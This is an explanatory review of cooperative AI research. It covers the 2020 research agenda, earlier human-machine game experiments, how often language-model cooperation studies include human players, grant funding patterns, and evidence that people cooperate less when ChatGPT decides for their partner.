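# Human-AI and AI-AI cooperation in language-model experiments since 2023

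## What did the 2020 agenda say about cooperation between people and AI systems?

Cooperative AI is a branch of AI research that studies how people, machines and organisations can reach outcomes that benefit them all. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gave the field its name and its first research agenda. Seven of the eight authors worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The lead author, Allan Dafoe, worked at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). According to GovAI's web page on the paper, the paper led to the creation of a $15 million foundation.

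The 2020 agenda came before researchers could readily use language models as players in experiments. Language models, such as GPT and Claude, are systems trained on text that researchers can prompt to play a game. From 2023, they made it cheap to run cooperation experiments without human participants.

Dafoe and colleagues use "cooperation problem" to mean a situation in which several parties could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. Suppose a driver in busy traffic wants to cross several lanes. The driver alongside is willing to open a gap, but only for someone who will keep moving and not stay in front. Both can get what they want only if the first driver can credibly promise to keep moving across.

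The difficulty of a cooperation problem depends largely on how far the parties' interests agree. In a common-interest game, whatever is better for one player is better for all, and the only difficulty is coordination, as in choosing which side of the road to drive on. In a pure-conflict game such as chess, one player's gain is always the other's loss, so the players have no reason to cooperate. Mixed-motive games lie between these extremes, with interests that partly agree and partly clash. Dafoe and colleagues point out that pure conflict is rare. There are 144 distinct games in which two players have two options each and only the ranking of the outcomes counts, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest.

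Three mixed-motive games recur in the experiments. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In the public goods game, each member of a group decides how much money to put into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and shares out equally. The group earns most if everyone contributes everything, but each member earns most by contributing nothing. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but people tend to reject unfair ones.

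Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, gives a general definition of a two-player social dilemma. Each player gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if the players have a reason to defect through greed (T − R > 0), fear (P − S > 0) or both. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Dafoe and colleagues use, R = 1, P = 0, T = 1.5 and S = −0.5, so greed and fear are both 0.5, and each player does better by defecting whatever the other does.

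Dafoe and colleagues thought that their discipline had spent too much effort on conflict. They used keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" to sort papers by kind of game, then compared how often other papers cited each kind. In machine learning and reinforcement learning (the training of agents by trial, error and reward), around 10–15% of citations to multi-agent work went to pure-conflict games, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research. The count did not consider whether the players were people or machines.

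### Who cooperates with whom

Dafoe and colleagues note that separate research communities study cooperation within human groups, among artificial agents, and between humans and artificial partners, while political and social scientists study states and firms. They expect the differences between these participants to matter. Machines that deal with other machines may exchange far more information, respond more closely to one another's strategies, and develop languages that people find hard to interpret. Such machines may also depend on their partners behaving within a narrow range. The solutions that emerge among them may therefore differ, for better or worse, from those found in human communities.

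Their example of a hybrid group of people and machines is self-driving cars in traffic with human drivers. Cars that performed well among other autonomous vehicles struggled to adapt to assertive human drivers, even those who only inched forward at an intersection. On their account, a machine's good performance with other machines is weak evidence of how it will perform with people. They argue that a machine is more likely to work well with people if its designers account for human mental shortcuts, cultural context and people's need to be able to interpret its movements. A machine's presence can also change how the people in a group treat one another.

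The 2020 agenda includes a six-panel diagram of the varieties of cooperation: two people cooperating; tools, such as translation software, that help them do so; a person and the AI agent that serves that person; two human-AI teams cooperating with each other; a planner who improves the rules for a whole population; and organisations with further cooperation nested inside them. No panel shows a person dealing directly with an AI system that works for somebody else. For the human-AI teams, the agenda predicts that advances in AI will allow the "nexus of cooperation" to move "down" to the two AI systems. Its example is Level V self-driving cars, which need no human driver. Two owners would still have their interests at stake on the road, but the cars would work out who goes first.

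The 2020 agenda includes machine-machine, human-machine and human-human cooperation in the field's scope, along with "more complex constellations". Dafoe and five co-authors made the case again in a comment in the journal *Nature* in May 2021. The University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021) gives the same three pairings in its account of the comment. According to that account, AI systems will increasingly interact with each other and with people, and researchers should also build social tools and infrastructure that help people cooperate. The comment emphasised people more than the diagram would suggest. Dafoe and his co-authors argued that assistants and recommendation algorithms already dealt with billions of people but had little understanding of them, and they thought cooperative intelligence was unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other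 AI research.

### Vertical and horizontal coordination

The 2020 agenda covers both cooperation between people and AI systems and cooperation among AI systems, but the claim that it gave them equal priority needs a good deal of qualification. Short summaries of the field can give that impression because they tend to list the two side by side. A topic page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, describes the aim as cooperation "between humans, machines, and institutions", and GovAI refers to cooperation "with and between AI systems".

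Dafoe and colleagues distinguish between vertical and horizontal coordination. In vertical coordination, one party, the principal, has priority, and the other is meant to carry out the principal's wishes. The standard case is a person directing an AI assistant. Horizontal coordination involves several principals whose preferences should all count, such as a buyer and a seller. Dafoe and colleagues place horizontal problems at "the heart of Cooperative AI". They leave vertical ones largely to research on human-machine interaction and on alignment, the effort to make an AI system's preferences match what its principal intends.

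The 2020 agenda distinguishes cooperative AI, which takes the parties' basic preferences as given and studies how they can do better together, from alignment, which is about getting the machine's preferences right. Once alignment succeeds, the person and the machine want the same thing, and the agenda calls such a pair "an edge case in the space of cooperation problems". It adds that work on alignment and human-machine interaction gives relatively little attention to bargaining, credible communication, trust and commitment, which are its main research priorities.

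A footnote supports this reading. In it, the authors describe a November 2020 white paper by Elisa Bertino and colleagues, written for the Computing Community Consortium, as similar in motivation but "focusing mostly on human-machine cooperation", so they evidently did not see their own paper that way. They also acknowledge that their review of earlier work leans heavily towards multi-agent research, the field most of them come from.

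Many problems between people and AI systems still fall within the field, because the distinction depends on whose interests count. A customer who haggles with a retailer's automated sales agent faces a horizontal problem because the retailer has interests too, but a customer who asks an aligned personal assistant to find the lowest price does not.

Dafoe and colleagues write that "perhaps the greatest challenge" in communication is common ground between humans and machines, meaning the background knowledge and vocabulary without which a message can't be understood. Where interests conflict, society has to decide what to demand of machines that talk to people, such as disclosing that they are machines and avoiding deception. They also ask how groups of people and machines devise and enforce norms, and whether the axioms behind familiar voting rules suit such groups. They cite earlier arguments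 that trust will be instrumental to cooperation between people and machines.

The 2020 agenda recommends studying common-interest and mixed-motive games over games of pure conflict. It predicts that much human-machine research will focus on common-interest games and calls for mixed-motive work to complement it. A mixed-motive game between a person and a machine would meet that request, and would meet it more fully if the machine's winnings mattered to a second person. Otherwise, the human player is the only person with a stake in the outcome.

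Two other 2020 agendas give people different roles. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, write about the risk that AI could lead to human extinction. They treat people as principals, stakeholders who delegate tasks to machines, and classify situations by the number of people and the number of systems, from single/single (one person, one system) to multi/multi. They argue that single/single delegation will not last, because once one person can delegate effectively to a powerful system, others will want a share of the control, and its makers or their rivals will have reason to copy it. Clifton, whose subject is catastrophic conflict involving advanced AI, considers people as players too. Clifton asks when people find a machine's commitments credible, and whether people, who usually assume that an opponent reasons less deeply than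 they do, also assume this of a computer. Clifton also asks how far today's behavioural evidence will still apply once people are used to intelligent machines. Where people are principals with AI delegates, Clifton worries mainly about threats, either against the delegate's resources or against whatever its human overseer ultimately values.

### What experiments with people had found

Dafoe and colleagues cite two experiments in which people played games with learning machines, one with mixed motives and one with common interests. Neither used a language model.

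Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, began by comparing 25 algorithms for repeated two-player games, on six measures of success and in games of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. Only one, called S++, was among the best on every measure at every length. S++ has a repertoire of strategies, which the researchers call experts, and an aspiration level α, the average payoff per round that it treats as achievable. It sets aside the experts whose potential payoff falls below α, follows one of the rest for m rounds, and then adjusts the aspiration level:

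α(t + m) = λ^m α(t) + (1 − λ^m) R

Here R is the average payoff over those m rounds, and λ is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The threshold rises after good results and falls after poor ones.

S++ soon cooperated with copies of itself, but when it was paired with people in four repeated games, the pairs reached the mutually cooperative outcome in fewer than 30% of rounds. People paired with other people did not cooperate consistently either. A trial with only machines would have shown that S++ could cooperate, but not that it had difficulty cooperating with people.

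Crandall and colleagues then gave the algorithm cheap talk, messages that have no direct effect on payoffs and bind nobody. The new version, S#, could send and respond to phrases from a fixed menu. According to MIT Technology Review's *AI Can Beat Us at Poker*, the menu had 19 phrases, including "Give me another chance" and a threat of punishment. Across three studies, 220 participants played 472 repeated games. In the last study, 66 people played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game called Alternator, and Chicken, in which two drivers are heading for a collision and each wants the other to swerve. The interface hid the partner's identity, and many players could not tell S# from a person.

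Exchanging messages doubled the proportion of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. Pairs of S#, however, did better than any pair that included a person, and even without messages they cooperated about as often as people who could talk. Crandall and colleagues attribute the gap to two human habits. Many participants stopped cooperating after cooperation was established, which almost always left them worse off, and a sizable portion broke some of their promises. S# based its messages on the moves it intended to make, so it usually did what it proposed. The researchers estimate that pairs of people would have done nearly as well as pairs of S# if they had sustained cooperation and kept their promises as S# did. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, a later study, starts from the finding that S# without messages cooperates substantially more with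 like-minded machines than with people.

In the common-interest experiment, the problems came mostly from the machines. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, plate it and deliver it, and each delivery earns both of them 20 points. The researchers had doubts about self-play, a method behind winning programs for Go and StarCraft in which an agent trains with copies of itself. If such a program plans for a perfect opponent, the opponent's mistakes can only help it. In the researchers' worked example, it plans for 3 points and gets 7. But when the payoff is shared, a program that plans for its partner's best move is harmed by the partner's mistakes, and in the example it gets 1 point instead of the 8 it planned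 for.

To test the idea, they recorded people playing with people, about 16 games in each of five kitchen layouts. They trained one imitator of human play on part of the recordings and a second on the rest, keeping the second as a test partner. One agent trained with the first imitator, while others trained only with themselves or with a population of similar agents. The others scored very well among themselves but drastically worse with the test partner. The agent trained with the first imitator did much better with that partner. Sixty people recruited online then each played all five layouts with one type of agent. The agent trained on human data did better than its rivals in three layouts and about as well as the better of them in the other two. The overall difference was statistically significant, but weaker than in simulation.

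Carroll and colleagues suspect that the gap was smaller with real players because people adapted to the agents. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents trained without human data usually allowed for only one direction of travel and kept colliding with their partner until the person gave way. Real people learned to work around such habits, but the simulated people could not. The simulations therefore made these agents look like worse partners than they were with real people. Simulated people can mislead about the size of a difference even when they correctly show which agents are better.

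The researchers also considered another explanation, that practice with any erratic partner, human-like or not, would have helped. They thought this unlikely, because training with a population of agents should also build robustness, yet it did not solve the problem. But they said that training across a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the loss. Later agents have done better with people. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people tried four agents. In the ring-shaped kitchen, participants scored higher with an agent that had learned several different conventions than the 3.25 they averaged with an expert human partner. The five kitchens remain a standard test. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reports scores on all of them, some from agents paired with each other and some from agents paired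 with "human proxies", which again stand in for people.

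## Do language-model cooperation studies mostly pit models against models?

Most language-model cooperation studies probably do pit models against models, if that means that no person plays in the game. No published review sorts cooperation experiments by who plays whom, so the exact share is unknown. The largest available count covers 270 studies on the social science of language models, a much wider subject than cooperation. It classifies 99 as studies of societies of models and 60 as studies of interactions between people and models. In a smaller table of 15 studies of strategic games, people played against a model in only two.

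### Five experimental designs

In a model-against-model study, every player is a language model. One example is *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation in social dilemmas. The players can be different models or copies of the same one, and at least one earlier study that *CoopEval* discusses used only copies.

A model can also play against a scripted opponent, a simple program that follows a fixed rule, such as always defecting or choosing at random. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) uses the potentially misleading term "mixed populations" for groups of language models and agents that choose at random. Its human data come from an earlier experiment in which no one interacted with a model.

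In a side-by-side study, people play people and models play models in the same game, and the researchers compare the results. Many researchers use a cheaper version, running only the models and taking the human figures from published experiments. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) and *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) both take this approach. Such papers contain many statements about people, but those people may have played years before the models existed.

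A mixed game has at least one person and at least one language model whose choices affect each other's payoffs. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), for instance, people play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a model.

In a delegated game, models play one another on instructions from people who receive the payoffs. Imas and colleagues built a marketplace where people wrote prompts for AI agents that then negotiated on their behalf, according to *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The people strongly affect the result, but they do not respond to the other side's moves during play. Only a mixed game shows how a person and a model react to each other.

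### People and models in separate groups

No person bargained with a model in the experiment that Qian and colleagues ran themselves. It is easy to mistake for a mixed game because it had 216 human participants and several language models, and the paper's title mentions tradeoffs "between humans and AI".

The participants, all based in the United States, traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each player began with ten chips of every colour. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player had a private value for every other colour, drawn at random between $0.10 and $1.00. These differences made trade worthwhile. If one player valued a blue chip at $0.20 and another at $0.90, the first could sell it to the second for green chips, and they would share the $0.70 difference. Each player proposed three swaps per game, and the other two accepted or declined at the same time. If both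 accepted, one was picked at random to make the trade. Everyone played two games, and the researchers paid each player $4 plus their gains from one of the games.

The researchers then gave the same starting positions to groups of language models, using GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They did the same with groups of Bayesian agents, purpose-built programs that estimate the other players' values and revise the estimates after each acceptance or refusal. They never mixed the three kinds of player, so "humans played exclusively against humans".

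To score the groups, Qian and colleagues calculated the most that perfect trading could achieve. Let v_ig be player i's value for a chip of colour g, and a_ig the number of those chips the player ends up with. The best allocation maximises the total value

Σ_i Σ_g v_ig a_ig

on two conditions: the number of chips of each colour stays the same, and no player finishes worse off than at the start. A group's score is its actual gain as a share of the gain under that allocation.

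In the three-colour version, GPT-4o reached about 62% of the bound and people 59%, a negligible difference. Across all versions, the Bayesian agents did best, at 74–80%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worst, at 42–45%.

People and GPT-4o reached similar totals but traded differently. People usually offered about as many chips as they asked for, and other people rejected many of these offers. The models tended to offer more chips than they requested, sometimes five for one, in trades that earned the proposer little and often lost it money. Other models generally accepted. GPT-4o also traded away its chips early and so missed better trades later. In the researchers' example, a player values blue chips at $0.30 and red ones at $0.10. The player swaps nine red for nine blue and gains $1.80. On the next turn, somebody offers ten blue for ten red, which would have gained the player $2.00, but the player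 has only one red chip left.

These results show how models trade with models and how people trade with people, but not how a person would respond to one of GPT-4o's generous offers. The person might accept it, or might notice how easily the model gives way and push for more. Qian and colleagues raise the second possibility, and they think it unclear whether people would keep making fair offers to negotiators that do not make them. Both models date from May 2024, so the side-by-side comparison may not hold for current models either.

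### The largest count

In *The Emergence of Social Science of Large Language Models*, Jia and Zhao (2025) reviewed research up to 19 September 2025 on language models as social objects. They collected 64,717 records from seven databases and removed duplicates and ineligible items, which left 15,227. Two reviewers then screened the titles and abstracts without seeing author names or journals, and kept 328. They obtained 316 of these in full and excluded 46, most of them because they were pure engineering or used a language model only as a tool, which left 270 studies.

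Jia and Zhao did not read the studies and assign them to categories, at least not at first. They turned each title and abstract into a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and had an algorithm divide the texts into three clusters. They named the clusters afterwards:

| Cluster | Typical subject | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social minds | Whether a model reasons about beliefs, makes moral judgements or shows bias | 111 | 41.1% |
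| LLM societies | How groups of models behave | 99 | 36.7% |
| LLM-human interactions | How people use, trust and respond to models | 60 | 22.2% |

The division is reproducible. Two experts sorted the same 270 studies into groups of 114, 98 and 58, and they agreed with the algorithm on 258 studies. Repeating the clustering on random subsets of the studies also gave nearly the same groups each time.

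The clusters are not well separated, however. A standard measure of separation, the silhouette, compares a, a study's average distance from the others in its own cluster, with b, its average distance from those in the nearest other cluster:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A value near 1 means the study fits its cluster well, and a value near 0 means it lies on the border between clusters. The average was 0.148, which is low, though it was the best result for any number of clusters from two to ten. The human cluster was the weakest of the three, with a median of 0.088, compared with 0.200 for LLM societies.

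The bigger problem in working out who plays whom is that the algorithm grouped studies by topic, which is an unreliable guide to their design. Akata and colleagues had models play repeated games with each other and with people, yet Jia and Zhao discuss this study under LLM societies. The experts also put a study there in which a model acted as devil's advocate for groups of people making decisions. Much of the human cluster has little to do with cooperation in the game-theoretic sense, covering trust in chatbots, creative writing, classroom use, productivity at work, romantic companions and phishing.

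The social minds cluster mostly covers what models do when researchers question them one at a time, so it bears little on the comparison. LLM societies make up 62% of the other 159 studies, a clear but not overwhelming majority. That share also includes studies of simulated towns, the spread of opinions and forecasts pooled from several models. The gap is probably wider among cooperation games alone, because Jia and Zhao treat games as one of five main themes in research on LLM societies, while their account of the human cluster centres on trust, learning and work. They give no figure for games, and their cut-off date excludes studies from the past year.

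### Counts limited to games

The main surveys of language models in games don't tally human and machine players, so they don't give a more precise number. *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios* (Feng, Dou and colleagues, 2024) sorts studies by type of game, by the abilities a model needs and by how researchers measure success. *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) separates the use of games to test models from the use of game theory to improve them and to predict their effects on society.

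Feng and colleagues include a table of results for 17 games, taken from eight papers. Four of the games have a human score, and those four come from two of the papers. The scores don't show how often people played models, because a human score can come from people playing among themselves, and a blank entry may only mean that the original paper did not report a comparable number. One benchmark also supplies eight of the 17 games, so the table is little evidence of what the field usually does. Elsewhere in the survey, the researchers describe several experiments in which people did play models, including a Prisoner's Dilemma study by Wang and colleagues with more than 1,100 participants.

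By contrast, the survey *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers only systems that include a person, so it cannot show what share of all research such systems make up. It defines the person's role as giving the system information, feedback or control to make it work better. It reports that collaboration towards a common goal is "by far the most common" type of interaction, so few of the systems it covers involve a person and a model with conflicting interests.

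*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) has the most useful table for this question. Teo, an independent researcher, argues that language models are poor substitutes for human subjects in strategic games, and lists 15 studies from 2022–2026 with the source of the human data for each. Here, each study counts once, even if it appears under several games, and is classed as pitting people against models only if Teo's entry describes human players or human choices against model opponents.

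| What the study had | Studies | Which |
|---|---|---|
| People facing models | 2 | Akata and colleagues; Barak and Costa-Gomes |
| Human data from earlier experiments or another reference source | 11 | The rest |
| No human data | 2 | Lorè and Heydari; Fish and colleagues |

Teo introduces all 15 studies as direct comparisons of models with human subjects, but according to the table, two had no human subjects. Some of the games, such as auctions and guessing contests, are not about cooperation. Teo lists ten of the studies under bargaining and cooperation, and of these only the one by Akata and colleagues had people play against models.

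Thirteen out of 15 is a large majority, but the sample is small and its selection could skew the result in either direction. Teo looked for comparisons with human behaviour, which should exclude the many model-against-model studies that make no such comparison. Including them would make mixed games a smaller share of the total. But the list also omits at least one mixed game, the large Prisoner's Dilemma experiment by Wang and colleagues. Teo also took many of the entries from abstracts, which can describe a study's design very briefly.

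No person played a model in any of the 13 studies, but the table also shows that "models against models" does not quite describe the imbalance. Teo does not record whom each model played. The list also includes the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say, so a model that plays it has no real opponent.

Researchers' own descriptions of the literature are consistent with the tally of Teo's table. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* divides previous work on models as experimental subjects into two themes: that models resemble people on average, and that their choices become more predictable as they become more capable. Neither theme is about how people and models play together. In March 2026, *Playing Against the Machine* described communication, one of the most reliable ways to increase cooperation between people, as "almost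 entirely untested in human–AI strategic interaction". This claim is weaker evidence than a count because it helps to justify the paper's own experiment.

### What a major funder supports

Grants show what researchers plan to do, not only what they have published. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in the field, had published summaries of 12 grants by 19 December 2024. By 22 July 2025 it had added five more and said another four were still to come. The table below sorts the 17 by the role each summary describes for people in the research. "Players" take part in the negotiation or game, and "judges" assess what AI systems do.

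| People's part | 12 grants to December 2024 | Five grants added by July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 1 (Jaques and Levine) | 1 (Doshi-Velez) |
| Possibly players | 1 (Chakraborty and Wellman) | 0 |
| Judges | 1 (Gerstenberg and Sadigh) | 0 |
| Possibly judges | 1 (Procaccia) | 0 |
| No stated part | 8 | 4 |

Natasha Jaques and Sergey Levine planned a benchmark for how language models negotiate, deceive and reason about others in conversation with people. Theirs is the only one of the 17 summaries that clearly describes people dealing with a model as another party. Mithun Chakraborty and Michael Wellman are working on ways to measure cooperation in settings that "may involve both humans and AI agents", without committing to either. Tobias Gerstenberg and Dorsa Sadigh ask participants to watch agents help or hinder one another and evaluate what happened. Ariel Procaccia's project combines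 many people's preferences into a single policy for an AI system and includes "subjective assessments" of the result, but it is unclear from the summary who makes them.

Finale Doshi-Velez's project is a borderline case. People negotiate in it, first members of the public in invented scenarios and then teams of real humanitarian negotiators, but the AI system helps them prepare and does not take part in the talks. The project therefore belongs with the 2020 agenda's tools for human cooperation rather than with mixed games.

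The tally relies on short summaries, so the eight early grants with no stated part for people may still have involved some. One of them, to Jakob Foerster and Christian Schroeder de Witt at Oxford, supports work on agents that adapt to others, including people, but its summary describes no experiment with people. Only three of the first 12 summaries mention language models, so the list covers cooperative AI in general more than language-model experiments.

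The early grants are split roughly evenly by money, though not by number. The four that definitely or possibly involve people total about $1.53 million, and the other eight total $1.19 million, £176,370 and €172,000. However, much of the $1.53 million went to research in which people serve as judges or their role is uncertain.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's funding rules explain some of the pattern. Its *Research Grants 2025* (2025) describes typical multi-agent problems as involving either several artificial agents or several people and at least one artificial agent. A game between one person and one model does not fit this description unless the model acts for a second person. The Foundation also generally turns down work on aligning one system with one person, and it gives lower priority to settings in which everybody wants the same thing, which counts against experiments like the Overcooked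 kitchens. Research involving people is still eligible, though, and Caltech's notice of the 2025 call lists "AI for Facilitating Human Cooperation" among its eight research areas.

The Foundation's largest recent call focuses even more on machines. Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) offers up to $10 million for research on the risks from large numbers of interacting AI agents with different owners. Its four priority areas are realistic test environments, the science of agent networks, infrastructure for agents' identities and commitments, and methods for overseeing groups of agents. People appear as the agents' owners and overseers, but none of the four areas is about how people behave when they deal with agents. Individual projects might still recruit human participants. The Foundation's index of announcements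 listed no winners as of 9 September 2026.

By contrast, the US National Science Foundation has awarded Princeton University $400,000 for a platform on which researchers can run behavioural experiments with groups of people and AI systems. The award, *Infrastructure to Study Human-AI Hybrid Interactions with Behavioral Experiments*, began in September 2025 and includes three case studies of different ways people and AI can interact in groups.

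## Do people cooperate less with a language model than with another person?

In games without conversation, people tend to cooperate somewhat less when they know a language model is deciding for the other side. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment with 2,905 participants, in which 56% cooperated in a Prisoner's Dilemma when a person made the partner's decision and 49% when ChatGPT made it. Such a gap is usually called the machine penalty, which *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) defines as people's tendency to cooperate less with machines than with humans. The gap does not appear in every experiment, and its causes probably differ from game to game.

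Researchers measure the machine penalty by keeping the game and payoffs the same and changing only who participants think their partner is. If 60% cooperate with a "person" and 50% with a "machine", the penalty is ten percentage points. The partner's behaviour must also stay the same, because participants would cooperate less with a partner that defected more often, whatever its label. Researchers can either give participants no feedback, so that they never see how the partner plays, or put the same program behind every label, which means deceiving participants. Crandall and colleagues could not measure the penalty in their games with S#, because the interface hid the partner's identity.

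### When ChatGPT decides for the partner

Dvorak and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses and tests. Their participants resembled the population of the United Kingdom fairly closely in age, gender and education. In each pair, one participant had "AI support", meaning that ChatGPT might make the decision for them. That participant received the money either way, so ChatGPT's decisions always had a human beneficiary.

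Everyone played five games for points that the researchers converted into pounds:

- In the ultimatum game, the players split 10 points. Responders stated the lowest offer they would accept.
- In the trust game, a sender with 5 points could send 2 of them to a receiver. The 2 points tripled to 6, and the receiver chose how many to send back.
- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player got 5 points if both cooperated and 3 if both defected. A lone defector got 8 and a lone cooperator 1.
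- In the Stag Hunt, each player got 8 points if both cooperated and 4 if both defected. A lone defector got 5 and a lone cooperator 1, so nobody gained by defecting against a cooperator. The only selfish reason to defect was fear that the other player would.
- In the coordination game, each player picked one of five planets. Each got 5 points if the two picks matched and 2 if they did not.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three arrangements. In one, ChatGPT took over the supported participant's decision half the time, at random. In another, supported participants chose whether to hand the decision to ChatGPT. In both arrangements, the other player made two choices, one in case a person decided and one in case ChatGPT did. In the third, supported participants could hand over their decision secretly, so the other player made a single choice without knowing whether a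 person or ChatGPT was deciding. Participants learned no results between games.

The table combines the two arrangements in which people knew who was deciding.

| What the participant did | Person decides for partner | ChatGPT decides for partner |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated in the Stag Hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Sent points in the trust game | 74% | 62% |
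| Points returned in the trust game (out of 6) | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Chose the most popular planet, Earth | 69% | 60% |
| Ultimatum offer (out of 10) | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Lowest acceptable ultimatum offer | 4.12 | 4.17 |

All seven differences are statistically significant, though the last is tiny. Dvorak and colleagues summarised each participant's decisions in an index of how much they contributed to payoffs. The index fell from 0.69 to 0.65 when ChatGPT took over at random, and from 0.71 to 0.63 when the partner chose to hand the decision over. The reaction was not significantly weaker among participants who had used ChatGPT before.

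Half the participants could personalise ChatGPT by answering seven questions about themselves, such as whether they preferred selfishness or altruism. Personalisation did not change how their partners treated ChatGPT. Participants thought it brought ChatGPT's decisions closer to the other person's wishes, but not close enough to represent that person adequately.

Some of people's caution toward ChatGPT was misplaced, because a January 2023 version always cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt and was more generous than people in the ultimatum game. But in the trust game it often sent points and returned few, so people had good reason not to trust it as a receiver. It also rarely chose Earth.

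Participants made their decisions for a human partner and for ChatGPT side by side, and the contrast may have encouraged some of them to treat the two differently. The gap might have been smaller if each participant had met only one kind of partner.

### When people are unsure who is deciding

Participants who did not know whether they faced a person or ChatGPT behaved like those who knew that a person was deciding, with payoff indices of 0.71 and 0.69 respectively. Dvorak and colleagues had predicted a lower index when participants did not know, but a fall would have been hard to detect. Participants who could secretly delegate to ChatGPT did so for 41% of their decisions, so a partner who reduced cooperation in proportion to the chance of meeting ChatGPT would have lowered the index by only 0.02–0.03. Still, the index was slightly higher, and participants did expect others to delegate.

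Participants let ChatGPT make 41% of their decisions when their partner would not know about it, and 38% when the partner would. When delegation was secret, the rate ranged from 28% in the Stag Hunt to 55% for the decision to send points in the trust game. These figures may overstate people's confidence in the model, because participants had to write a short justification for every decision they made themselves. They may also have delegated to avoid blame for a selfish choice.

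A later experiment did find a fall under uncertainty. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, studied groups of four in which people made all the final decisions but some might consult an AI system first. In the public goods game, each player had 20 tokens. If player i contributed g_i tokens, that player's payoff was

20 − g_i + 0.4 × (total contributions).

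Each contributed token therefore earned the group 1.6 but left its contributor 0.6 worse off. Participants who could not use AI contributed 9.53 tokens on average when nobody else could use it either, and 7.39 when others might use it, a fall of 22%. (The paper gives 29%, which is the difference divided by the lower figure.) Contributions also fell, from 12.62 to 10.40, in a game where the group's return depended on its lowest contribution.

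Unequal access to AI might explain why the two experiments disagree. In Dvorak and colleagues' secret arrangement, every participant took a turn with AI support, whereas Atella-Suri and Kube barred some participants from using AI and told them that the ban did not apply to everyone. Those participants may have resented the ban or worried about being outwitted. They also felt more distant from group members who might use AI. The proportion of people willing to match others' contributions barely changed, which suggests that the possibility of AI use changed what participants expected of others more than how they responded to them.

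Disclosure also mattered before language models. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from 2019 that Atella-Suri and Kube describe, people cooperated more with bots than with other people, but the difference disappeared once participants learned they were playing a bot.

### What people expect a model to do

*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) studies people's beliefs about language models using a guessing game called the beauty contest. Three players each pick a whole number from 0 to 100. The player closest to two-thirds of the average wins £3, and tied players share the prize.

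The best number depends on what the others choose. If both opponents choose y, a player hits the target exactly with the number x for which

x = (2/3) × (2y + x)/3, or x = 4y/7.

That number is about 29 against two opponents who choose 50. If the opponents reason the same way and choose 29, it is about 16, and one more round brings it to 9. Players who continue indefinitely arrive at zero. If all three choose zero, nobody can do better by switching, so zero is the game's Nash equilibrium. A low number therefore usually means that the player expects the others to reason several steps ahead.

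The 72 participants, students at one university, chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. Half of them chose lower numbers against the models, by about 18 on average, while a smaller group chose higher ones, by about 7. Much of the difference came from people choosing zero, which three participants (4%) did against students and 11 (15%) did against the models.

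Barak and Costa-Gomes asked participants to explain their choices. Six of the 11 who chose zero against the models expected them to reason their way to zero. Four others expected the models to cooperate by choosing zero so that everyone could share the prize. But the models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, had both chosen 50, so any number below 50 would have won the full £3.

The result is fairly weak, because everyone played against people before playing against the models and may have understood the game better by then. In three of the four sessions, participants practised on several other versions before playing the three-person game against students, and there the gap shrinks to 4.1 points and is no longer statistically significant. The beauty contest also can't show a machine penalty, because the prize is fixed at £3. The players cannot earn more as a group by cooperating, and choosing a low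 number is not selfish. The experiment does suggest that some people expect a model to play differently from a person, and that they can be wrong about what the difference will be.

### One model under three names

In *When Trust Collides*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people play against the same program under three different descriptions. Thirty people aged 18 to 29, most of whom used language models almost every day, each played three 50-round Prisoner's Dilemma games. The researchers described one opponent as a person, one as a program following fixed rules, and one as a language model. All three were GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to maximise its own score.

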